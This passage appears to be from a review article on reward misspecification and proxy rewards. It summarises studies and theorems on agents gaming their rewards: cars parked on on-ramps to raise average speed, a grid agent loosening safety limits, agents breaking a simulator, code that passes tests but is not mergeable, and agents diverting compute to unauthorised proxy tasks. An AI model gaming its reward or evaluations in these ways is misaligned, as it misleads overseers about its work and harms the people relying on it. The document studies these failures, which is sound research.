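Mechergui and Sreedharan's simplest example has two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up, so any reward that looks right to the user makes the agent press the unsafe switch. They use this example to prove that sometimes no single reward function can satisfy the user's expectations in both the user's model of the environment and the actual environment. They argue that this rules out methods that look for one reward to fit both the intended and the actual environment, such as inverse reward design, which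 infers the true reward from the proxy.

The impossibility proof depends on what the user can reward. In this setting, a reward attaches to a state and the action taken there, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so the user can only reward pressing a switch. If the user could reward reaching the safe state, one reward would work in both models, because the agent knows which switch leads there. The impossibility is a real problem when nobody can measure the outcome and the designer has to reward the actions expected to produce it.

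Their method for avoiding such failures infers the user's expectations from the reward. It assumes that the agent knows Dᴴ and that the user has only two kinds of expectation, states to reach and states to avoid. In the user's model, a state that every optimal policy visits might be a goal, and a state that none visits might be one to avoid. The agent then looks for a policy in its own model that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If none exists, it asks the user about the states that prevent one, for example whether it has to avoid a certain cell. It continues until it finds a policy, shows that none can exist or runs out of states to ask about.

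Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid with up to 144 cells. In one kind, the robot could use a moving walkway that the human didn't know about. In the others, the human was wrong about obstacles, doors, terrain or paths. The method used an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes even on the largest. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which used no questions, violated an average of roughly one to six expectations. An older method that also uses questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

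The new method violated no expectations, but that follows from its design and the test conditions. The agent had an exact copy of the human's model, and a program answered every question correctly. A person who didn't know the walkway existed might not have a ready answer to a question about the cells beyond it.

### What designers expect a reward to do

The last assumption is about the agent model. Even someone who describes the environment correctly can misjudge which behaviour a reward will favour. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design reward functions this way.

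The participants came from four American research universities and included 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

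A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise encodes the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, such as quenching thirst. Booth and colleagues checked the submitted reward functions by calculating the best policy for each one. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83%) led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners.

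One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 a step. Ignoring discounting, we can work out roughly when a trip to the food is worthwhile:

- If the food is three steps away, the agent arrives before it gets thirsty 73% of the time. It can then eat for about ten steps, which earns about 5 more than staying at the water. The thirsty walk back costs 0.55 a step compared with staying, or 1.65 in total.
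- If the food is nine steps away, the walk back costs 4.95, nearly the whole gain. The agent also gets there in time on only 39% of its trips.

In the second layout, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

Booth and colleagues trace most of these failures to how participants thought about rewards. In recorded comments, 83% of participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, while only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty because that seemed better than being thirsty, which made it optimal to drink forever.

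The researchers also found that many rewards suited only one way of training. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted: with at least one of three standard algorithms, one of their earlier rewards did much better than the one they submitted. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored about 1,000.

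The 68% is better evidence that rewards don't carry over between algorithms than that the participants chose badly, because the algorithm that exposed the difference may not have been the one the participant had used. A separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions supports this interpretation. When the discount factor was changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the rewards had almost no correlation with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The 53% is more robust because it comes from calculating the best policy and doesn't depend on any particular training run.

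The study covered a single small game with a known measure of success, and most of the participants were students. Newer studies have used more experienced people but smaller groups. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants sometimes also saw a score from −1 to 1 that measured how well each reward agreed with a person's preferences between examples of behaviour. With the score, they chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often.

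Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners, all with master's degrees or doctorates, to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Participants could watch 15 pairs of video clips, see which clip in each pair an expert preferred and check which one their own reward ranked higher. Five participants had only this information, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. For the six who also saw the agreement score, the rate was 63%. With such small groups, both averages are very uncertain. Participants adjusted their weights 44 to 50 times on average. They didn't have to invent any features, because the researchers supplied eight and assumed these were enough.

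Language models now write many reward functions, but they need the same information about the task. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving without any data from the environment. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often produced a reward no better aligned than one written without any description. The researchers did better by generating imagined outcomes, asking which of two was preferable and fitting the weights to the answers. A language model guessed the range of each feature to generate the outcomes. Some of the combinations could never occur, and the designer still depends on the model identifying the right features.

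### Which assumptions testing can expose

The usual test is to train an agent on the proxy and watch what it does. This exposes faults that appear in the design environment, as those in the boat race, the StarCraft battles and NetHack did during training or a competition. The tester has to watch the behaviour, because someone who read only the scores would have concluded that the boat raced better than a human.

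A test also shows only what the current agent does under the current reward. When the StarCraft researchers stopped the agents from exploiting the regenerating shields, the agents broke the simulator itself.

Testing in more situations would catch some errors in the world model. In Hungry Thirsty, 25 of the 30 rewards would have passed a test with food and water in neighbouring corners, but 11 of those 25 failed when food and water were in opposite corners. The game chose a layout at random for each new agent, and only four of the 12 possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained one agent on a reward therefore had a two in three chance of missing the hard case. Testing all 12 layouts would have solved this, but only because the layouts could be listed in advance. A designer who hasn't thought of lava can't include it in a test. The two sensors that always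 agree in the design environment pose the same problem, since the tester would have to find or build a place where they disagree.

A designer can train with another algorithm or discount factor to check whether the reward works only with the original setup. But each extra run takes time, and Muslimani and colleagues point out that repeatedly adjusting a reward to fix the behaviour of trained agents can cause overfitting.

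Testers can miss some failures even while watching them happen. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores for a robot arm that pressed buttons and opened drawers (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for the assistive robots (0.36) and the simulated humanoids (0.26). A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, and the forward speed of a flailing body is difficult to judge. The study also used a vision-language model as a judge, and the model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The team rendered the clips again after a person noticed the problem.

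Two raters are very few, and a low correlation could be due to problems with either the video or the benchmark. For the humanoids, the benchmark was clearly part of the problem. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward.

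Designers can catch some errors before any training by comparing the reward with a description of the environment, but they first have to record the assumptions behind the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for training systems to write and repair code, lists misaligned proxies among the common failures and calls for explicit reporting of how designers built their rewards. For CoastRunners, it would have been enough to write down the assumption that targets do not reappear, since anyone could have found it to be false by playing the game for a few minutes.

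## What happens to the things the reward cannot measure?

An agent with limited effort will generally put too little of it into qualities that don't affect its reward. The loss is limited if the agent can only neglect those qualities, but it can be far larger if the agent can sacrifice them to increase its reward. Economists developed the theory of neglect for human workers well before researchers applied it to AI.

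### Teachers and contractors

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and give up whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent whose work the principal can't fully observe. Pay affects how hard the agent works and, when the job has several tasks, how the agent divides its attention among them.

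In the model, the teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, which the tests measure, and into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the tests contain no error and the teacher still does some of both, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. C₂₂ is the rate at which extra work on higher-order thinking gets harder for the teacher. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the bonus should be 1, the full value of the work on basic skills. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time and C₁₂ is 0.5, the bonus should fall to 0.5. If teaching the basics makes the rest easier and C₁₂ is −0.5,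 the bonus should rise to 1.5.

In an example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a client renovating a home can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the client asks. If there were any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put all of their effort into punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

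This solution is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. The equivalent of a fixed wage is a constant reward, which cannot guide training because every policy scores the same. The contractor's fixed wage works only because people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that this assumption hardly matters in models with one task but can matter a great deal in models with several. A language model may have learned to do useful work before its reward training begins, whereas a robot that starts with random movements has not.

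### A model of an agent under evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this theory to AI. They make five assumptions, which they call axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions, N in all.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is smaller than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort, B.
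- Each tool the agent can use adds at least one quality, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one correctly to the other.

Each quality i has a value wᵢ to the designer and improves with effort, but with diminishing returns. The reward gives each measured quality a weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it weighted each measured quality by λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and each unmeasured quality by (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour instead of the designer's actual goals. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation.

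They prove from the first four axioms that the unmeasured qualities never get more effort than the designer's own weights would give them, and that the total value is lower. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

Suppose a coding agent's work has two qualities, passing tests and being easy to read, each worth 1 per unit. The level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has one unit of effort to divide between them. The reward measures only the tests, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.8. The agent's weight on tests is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and its weight on readability is 0.2. The agent's best effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its weight, so effort splits 1 to 0.04, or about 0.96 to 0.04. The total value is √0.96 + √0.04, or about 1.18. An even split would give 1.41, so the designer loses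 about 17% of that value.

The agent divides its effort in the same proportions whatever its budget. With 44% more effort, it would produce as much total value as an ideal agent with one unit of effort, and its code would be easier to read than before. In this model, as long as the evaluation stays the same, a more capable agent is always better for the designer, although it always wastes part of its capability.

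Wang and Huang define a distortion index, Dᵢ, as the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's weight. They read an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign of too little. This reading can mislead, because with a fixed budget only the ratio between the indices matters. In the example, the index is 1 for tests and 0.2 for readability, yet the effort on tests rises from 0.50 to 0.96.

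The index is attractive because a designer can calculate it before deployment. If the reward comes from a neural network, its gradients give the weights rᵢ. Experts or users have to supply the weights wᵢ, and someone has to list the qualities first. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a version of the index that measures how well a set of test cases covers each quality on a list. If honesty is on the list and no test case targets it, the library flags it as uncovered. The library can't flag a quality that nobody listed, so it would not warn an engineer like Alice, who never thought of lava.

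*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, treats underinvestment in unmeasured qualities as a separate mechanism from exploiting tests or manipulating the environment in which they run. It recommends against combining these mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking. An agent can neglect unmeasured qualities without malice, and may do so without taking any suspicious action that a monitor could catch.

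### Do more tools make neglect worse?

Wang and Huang apply the fifth axiom to agents with tools. If a fraction α of the pairs of tools interact, T tools bring at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities, which grows roughly with the square of T. Evaluating each quality takes resources. If those resources grow more slowly than T², the share of qualities they cover shrinks towards zero, and Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound.

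The part about coverage follows from the axiom, but the part about severity doesn't. As the agent gains tools, its weight on each unmeasured quality stays at (1 − λ)wᵢ, and only the share of qualities that are unmeasured grows. The proof also relies on the loss always rising as coverage falls, which the main result doesn't establish.

The table extends the coding example on the assumption that every pair of tools interacts and that the evaluation covers three qualities per tool. The last two columns show how much of the ideal value is lost.

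| Tools | Qualities | Share evaluated | Loss if each measured quality has a reward weight of 1 | Loss if the reward weights always add up to the number of qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 210 | 29% | 24% | 38% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 6% | 21% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.6% | 4% | 90% |

If each measured quality keeps the same reward weight, the loss eventually shrinks, because a few measured qualities among half a million can't take up much of the agent's effort, and the agent spreads the rest according to the designer's own weights. If the whole reward is concentrated on the few measured qualities, the loss keeps growing. Wang and Huang's axioms don't determine which case occurs. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation ignores, but they report no such experiment.

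They also consider the objection that one evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance, including how the tools work together. They answer that a single score covers only one dimension, but this confuses the number of scores the evaluator gives with the number of qualities that affect each score. The reward in their own model is a single number, and if it included every quality with the right weight, the agent would divide its effort perfectly. The evaluator is limited instead by what it can perceive.

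### When the agent can use up what the reward leaves out

The worst the coding agent can do is ignore readability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that can also sacrifice valuable things that already exist. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever, and each has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually and, given enough time, maximizes the proxy.

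Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community), and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible utility, 20, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that for every pair of attributes they used as the proxy, utility eventually fell below where it started.

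Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would still be changing.

A floor might be tolerable, so this doesn't yet show that the result is bad. The second theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls without limit. To illustrate them, let x be the proxy and y an unmeasured attribute, with x + y at most 0, so that each unit of x eventually requires giving up a unit of y. Let utility be 10 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so that each unit of an attribute matters more when there is less of it. The agent starts at x = −1 and y = 1, where utility is 6.9. As it trades y for x, utility rises to 8 when both are 0, then falls to 6.9 at x = 1, −10 at x = 3, and −138 at x = 5.

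The first condition is that, for every level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that the set is limited in every direction. Pushing any attribute far enough must make the state either impossible or undesirable. This condition would fail if utility were x + y, because the agent could trade y for x forever while utility stayed at 0.

The second condition is that at least one unmeasured attribute has a low enough floor. If y couldn't fall below −1, the agent would stop at x = 1 with a utility of 6.9, exactly where it started. The worse the outcome one wants to prove, the lower the floor has to be. The loss is therefore finite in any one problem with fixed floors, and unbounded only across a series of problems with lower and lower floors.

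The proof that these conditions guarantee a loss is short:

1. Take all the feasible states with a utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set.
2. From that state, lower an unmeasured attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. If the floor is low enough, the new state is feasible.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u.
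4. An agent that pushes the proxy as high as possible must eventually exceed the best score in the set, and its utility then falls below u.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the compactness condition holds in an ordinary case, where the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

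A reward function can include every attribute people value and still be inadequate. Neth objected that a proxy might do this but simplify how the attributes combine. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this objection. Its model includes proxies that rise with every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. The agent then ends up at a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that some proxy of this kind leads to a utility of η or less if and only if one of these states has a utility of η or less. For example, suppose a restaurant's agent has perfect data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, and its proxy rises with both. The proxy may still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction has fallen to nothing.

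The result proves that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. This matters because the theorem allows any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes, however contrived. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is stronger in this respect because, under their conditions, every proxy that omits an attribute causes the loss.

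### What counts as a catastrophe

The coding agent's shortfall and the collapse of y are different kinds of failure, but a comparison with the best possible outcome would show only that both fall short of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two other reference points.

Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, that lies between two values. The first, called the contemporary value, V₀, is the value of the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The second, called the primordial value, results when a highly capable agent knows the environment but maximises a reward function chosen without any information about the environment or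 what the designer wants. A robot with such a reward function might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary pattern in its camera image.

The same three researchers later replaced both reference points. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it, which they call the baseline value. The other end of the scale, the orthogonal value, is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

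V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In the paper's small grid example, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A more intuitive example comes from the building game Minecraft, where people have spent a long time building a city and would continue without the agent. A simple course of events unrelated to their preferences might fill the world with random blocks or empty air, erasing the city. That is still far better than the worst case, in which an agent deliberately builds the city they would most hate. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

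This definition distinguishes neglect from destruction. Wang and Huang's coding agent produces a value of 1.18, below the ideal of 1.41, but without the agent there would be no code and the value would be 0, so it does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent eventually leaves people worse off than they were before they switched it on.

### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a designer writes a proxy reward over outcomes, and an agent that knows the environment picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper's central assumption is that, given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment, so someone who knew the true reward would learn nothing more about the environment from the proxy. The assumption fits a designer like Alice, who wrote her reward without knowing there would be lava.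 A designer who visited the site and adjusted the reward to fit what was there would violate it.

Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold V†. Their lower bound is

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are given in the brackets, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. In each environment, there is a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome. Averaging this probability over the environments the agent might be in gives one number for each outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

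A simplified case explains the factor 1/p. Suppose all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and in any one environment the agent can reach only the outcomes in one group. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group will be reachable, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in most of the million groups. If the outcomes' values are independent, the designer needs separate information for each group. A designer who knew which group was reachable would have to get only that group right, which would take about a million times less information.

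The formula alone doesn't show that the requirement is impractical. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many digital photographs. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures for a coding agent. They suggest that describing one outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

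However, the designer only has to identify an acceptable outcome, which can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a thousand were acceptable, about ten bits would be enough to pick one out. The designer would need terabytes only if acceptable outcomes were extraordinarily rare. That may be true of complete histories of a large software system, but the paper gives no estimate.

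The assumption that outcomes have independent values is also very strong. Under it, learning that a blackout in one city is bad gives us no information about the value of a blackout in the next. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into classes with the same value, and the bound then depends on the probability that the agent can reach a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the classes must still have independent values, so the theorem doesn't cover a designer who can rule out many different disasters with one general rule.

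### Limiting capability

The agent in this model does harm because it is competent. In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. A less competent agent that made random changes to the software would probably never get a change accepted.

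They therefore also study a weaker agent, which starts from the best uninformed policies and balances the proxy reward against a penalty for moving away from them. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimisation let this agent do better than the contemporary value V₀, provided only that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

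The theorem doesn't identify the right strength or guarantee that a particular proxy will help. The same problem arises with the agent that trades y for x. Stopping at x = 0 would give the highest utility, but the proxy score rises at the same rate before and after that point, so a designer who looked only at the score wouldn't know when to stop.

### Relaxing the assumptions

These results share some assumptions about resources, optimisation, the reward and the agent's motives, and they don't all depend on them equally.

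An agent neglects unmeasured tasks when they compete with measured ones for its limited effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the opposite case, complementarity, in which effort on one task makes effort on another easier. Rewarding the measured task can then improve both, as in the example of the teacher whose bonus should rise to 1.5. Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning might make an answer both more accurate and more coherent even if only accuracy is rewarded. They argue that this reduces neglect but doesn't remove it unless the unmeasured qualities improve exactly in step with the measured ones.

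The unbounded loss also requires that the agent can trade one attribute for another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent must leave the unmeasured attributes unchanged, and the proxy weighs the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The information bound depends on how rare good outcomes are and how little the designer knows about which ones the agent can reach. It doesn't involve a budget, so giving the agent more resources wouldn't remove it.

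Weaker optimisation removes the guarantees of severe loss, but it doesn't prevent neglect. Wang and Huang's agent splits its effort 0.96 to 0.04 whether its budget is tiny or huge. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies only to an agent that optimises the proxy as far as possible, and Goldilocks' Law shows that a restrained agent can be useful.

Even very strong optimisation isn't always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models stronger optimisation as a higher threshold that the proxy must exceed, and examines what happens to the goal in the cases above it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the effect depends on how common extreme values are in the distributions of the goal and the measurement error, known as their tails. If extremely good results are more common than extremely large errors, a very high score probably reflects a good result,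 and optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. A cleaning robot that can cover its own camera can produce a large error at any time, so a distribution of errors measured before training may be a poor guide to later errors.

The proofs of loss by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Marklund and colleagues apply to a proxy that the designer sets only once. If the designer can revise the proxy or switch the agent off, the losses are no longer guaranteed, but the designer still has to notice the problem in time. Wang and Huang's result applies whenever some quality is unmeasured, so the agent will still neglect something after a revision, and each revision may only change which quality it neglects.

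The results depend most on the assumption that the agent does not care about what the reward leaves out. In the coding example, the loss was 17% with λ at 0.8. It would be 5% with λ at 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.2. Most of the loss therefore disappears well before the agent fully shares the designer's goals.

A little concern is less reassuring when the agent can destroy things. Suppose the agent that trades y for x also counts the harm to y, but at a fraction κ of its true weight, so that it maximises x − κe⁻ʸ. The loss is now bounded, but it can still be very large. The agent stops at a definite point, where utility is 10 − κ − 1/κ. If κ is 0.5, utility ends at 7.5, up from 6.9 at the start. If κ is 0.1, it ends at about 0, and if κ is 0.01, it ends at −90.

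In Marklund and colleagues' model, any concern the agent learns before it acts is part of the proxy, so the information behind it counts towards the bound. A language model trained on a huge body of human writing may contain a lot of information about what people value. But the same writing describes the world the agent will act in, so the proxy would no longer be independent of the environment. The theorem wouldn't then apply as stated.

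*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, considers AI agents that value both their firm's profit and a proxy score. Each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns the score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. If agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then brings in more profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

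Prices can restrain the agents in this way only because the agents put some weight on profit. The restraint also weakens if diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Such a loss would reduce profits but not proxy scores, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes worth less to the agents. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values for the economic model's parameters, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion. These estimates are guesses, and nobody has yet measured how much weight real agents put on the profits of the firms that use them.

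## How large is the gap in practice?

The gap can be close to zero, or so large that a high proxy score is no evidence of success at the true goal. Measuring it requires scoring the same behaviour twice, once with the proxy and once with a measure closer to the true goal. This is easy in a simulator, where researchers write both reward functions. For real software or patients, it takes expert reviewers or detailed records.

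### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, set out to study reward hacking systematically in four simulated environments:

- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers.
- In the pandemic simulator, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
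- In the blood glucose simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and paired each with a true reward that the agent never received. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. Others substituted one concept for another, such as average speed for commuting time. The researchers also put a proxy that ignored political cost in this group. One proxy was too narrow in scope because it measured speed only near the point where cars merge, much as a city might monitor only its highways and push congestion onto local streets.

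For each environment, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. Under four of those five, it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

One abrupt drop occurred on a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose all 20 cars travel at 90 km/h if one of them merges, but the other 19 travel at 100 km/h if it stays stopped on the ramp. Stopping raises the average speed from 90 to 95 km/h, even though one car never arrives.

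Larger networks trained on the pandemic proxy that ignored political cost imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Some people would call that good policy, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward included political cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which reuses the simulator, gives political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections, and gives the level of restrictions a weight of 0.1.

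Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent a better view of infections, but the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, however, larger networks increased both the true reward, which was the game score, and one proxy, which rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Both rose because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints, which earn points.

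The proxies weren't obviously bad choices. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, early in training and again at its best proxy score. The two rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even at the later point. Average speed on the highway with the on-ramp was the only proxy with a negative correlation.

Several of these proxies produced acceptable behaviour in weaker agents, so the experiments are good evidence that optimisation can widen the gap. They can't show how often it does so elsewhere, because the researchers made the proxies faulty on purpose. Nothing was hidden from the researchers either, since they could compute the commuting time and chose to leave it out.

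Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later measured the damage in three of these environments and in the tomato world. They started from a reasonable policy (in traffic, a standard model of human driving), then trained one agent on the proxy and another on the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The scales differ between rows, so the last column divides the loss from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the true reward.

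| Environment | Starting policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | 41 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | 18 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |

In all four cases, a designer would have done better to keep the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the traffic result by noting that in ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, and hardly anyone parks on an on-ramp indefinitely. Training took the agent into a situation where that correlation didn't hold.

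The two teams chose different true rewards for the diabetic patient. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, as a poorer patient might. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. Their larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues made cost the proxy and health the true reward, and their agent let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The size of the damage therefore depends on what the researchers decided the patient wanted.

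### Code that passes its tests

Software gives fairer evidence of the gap's size, because developers don't write tests to mislead anyone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

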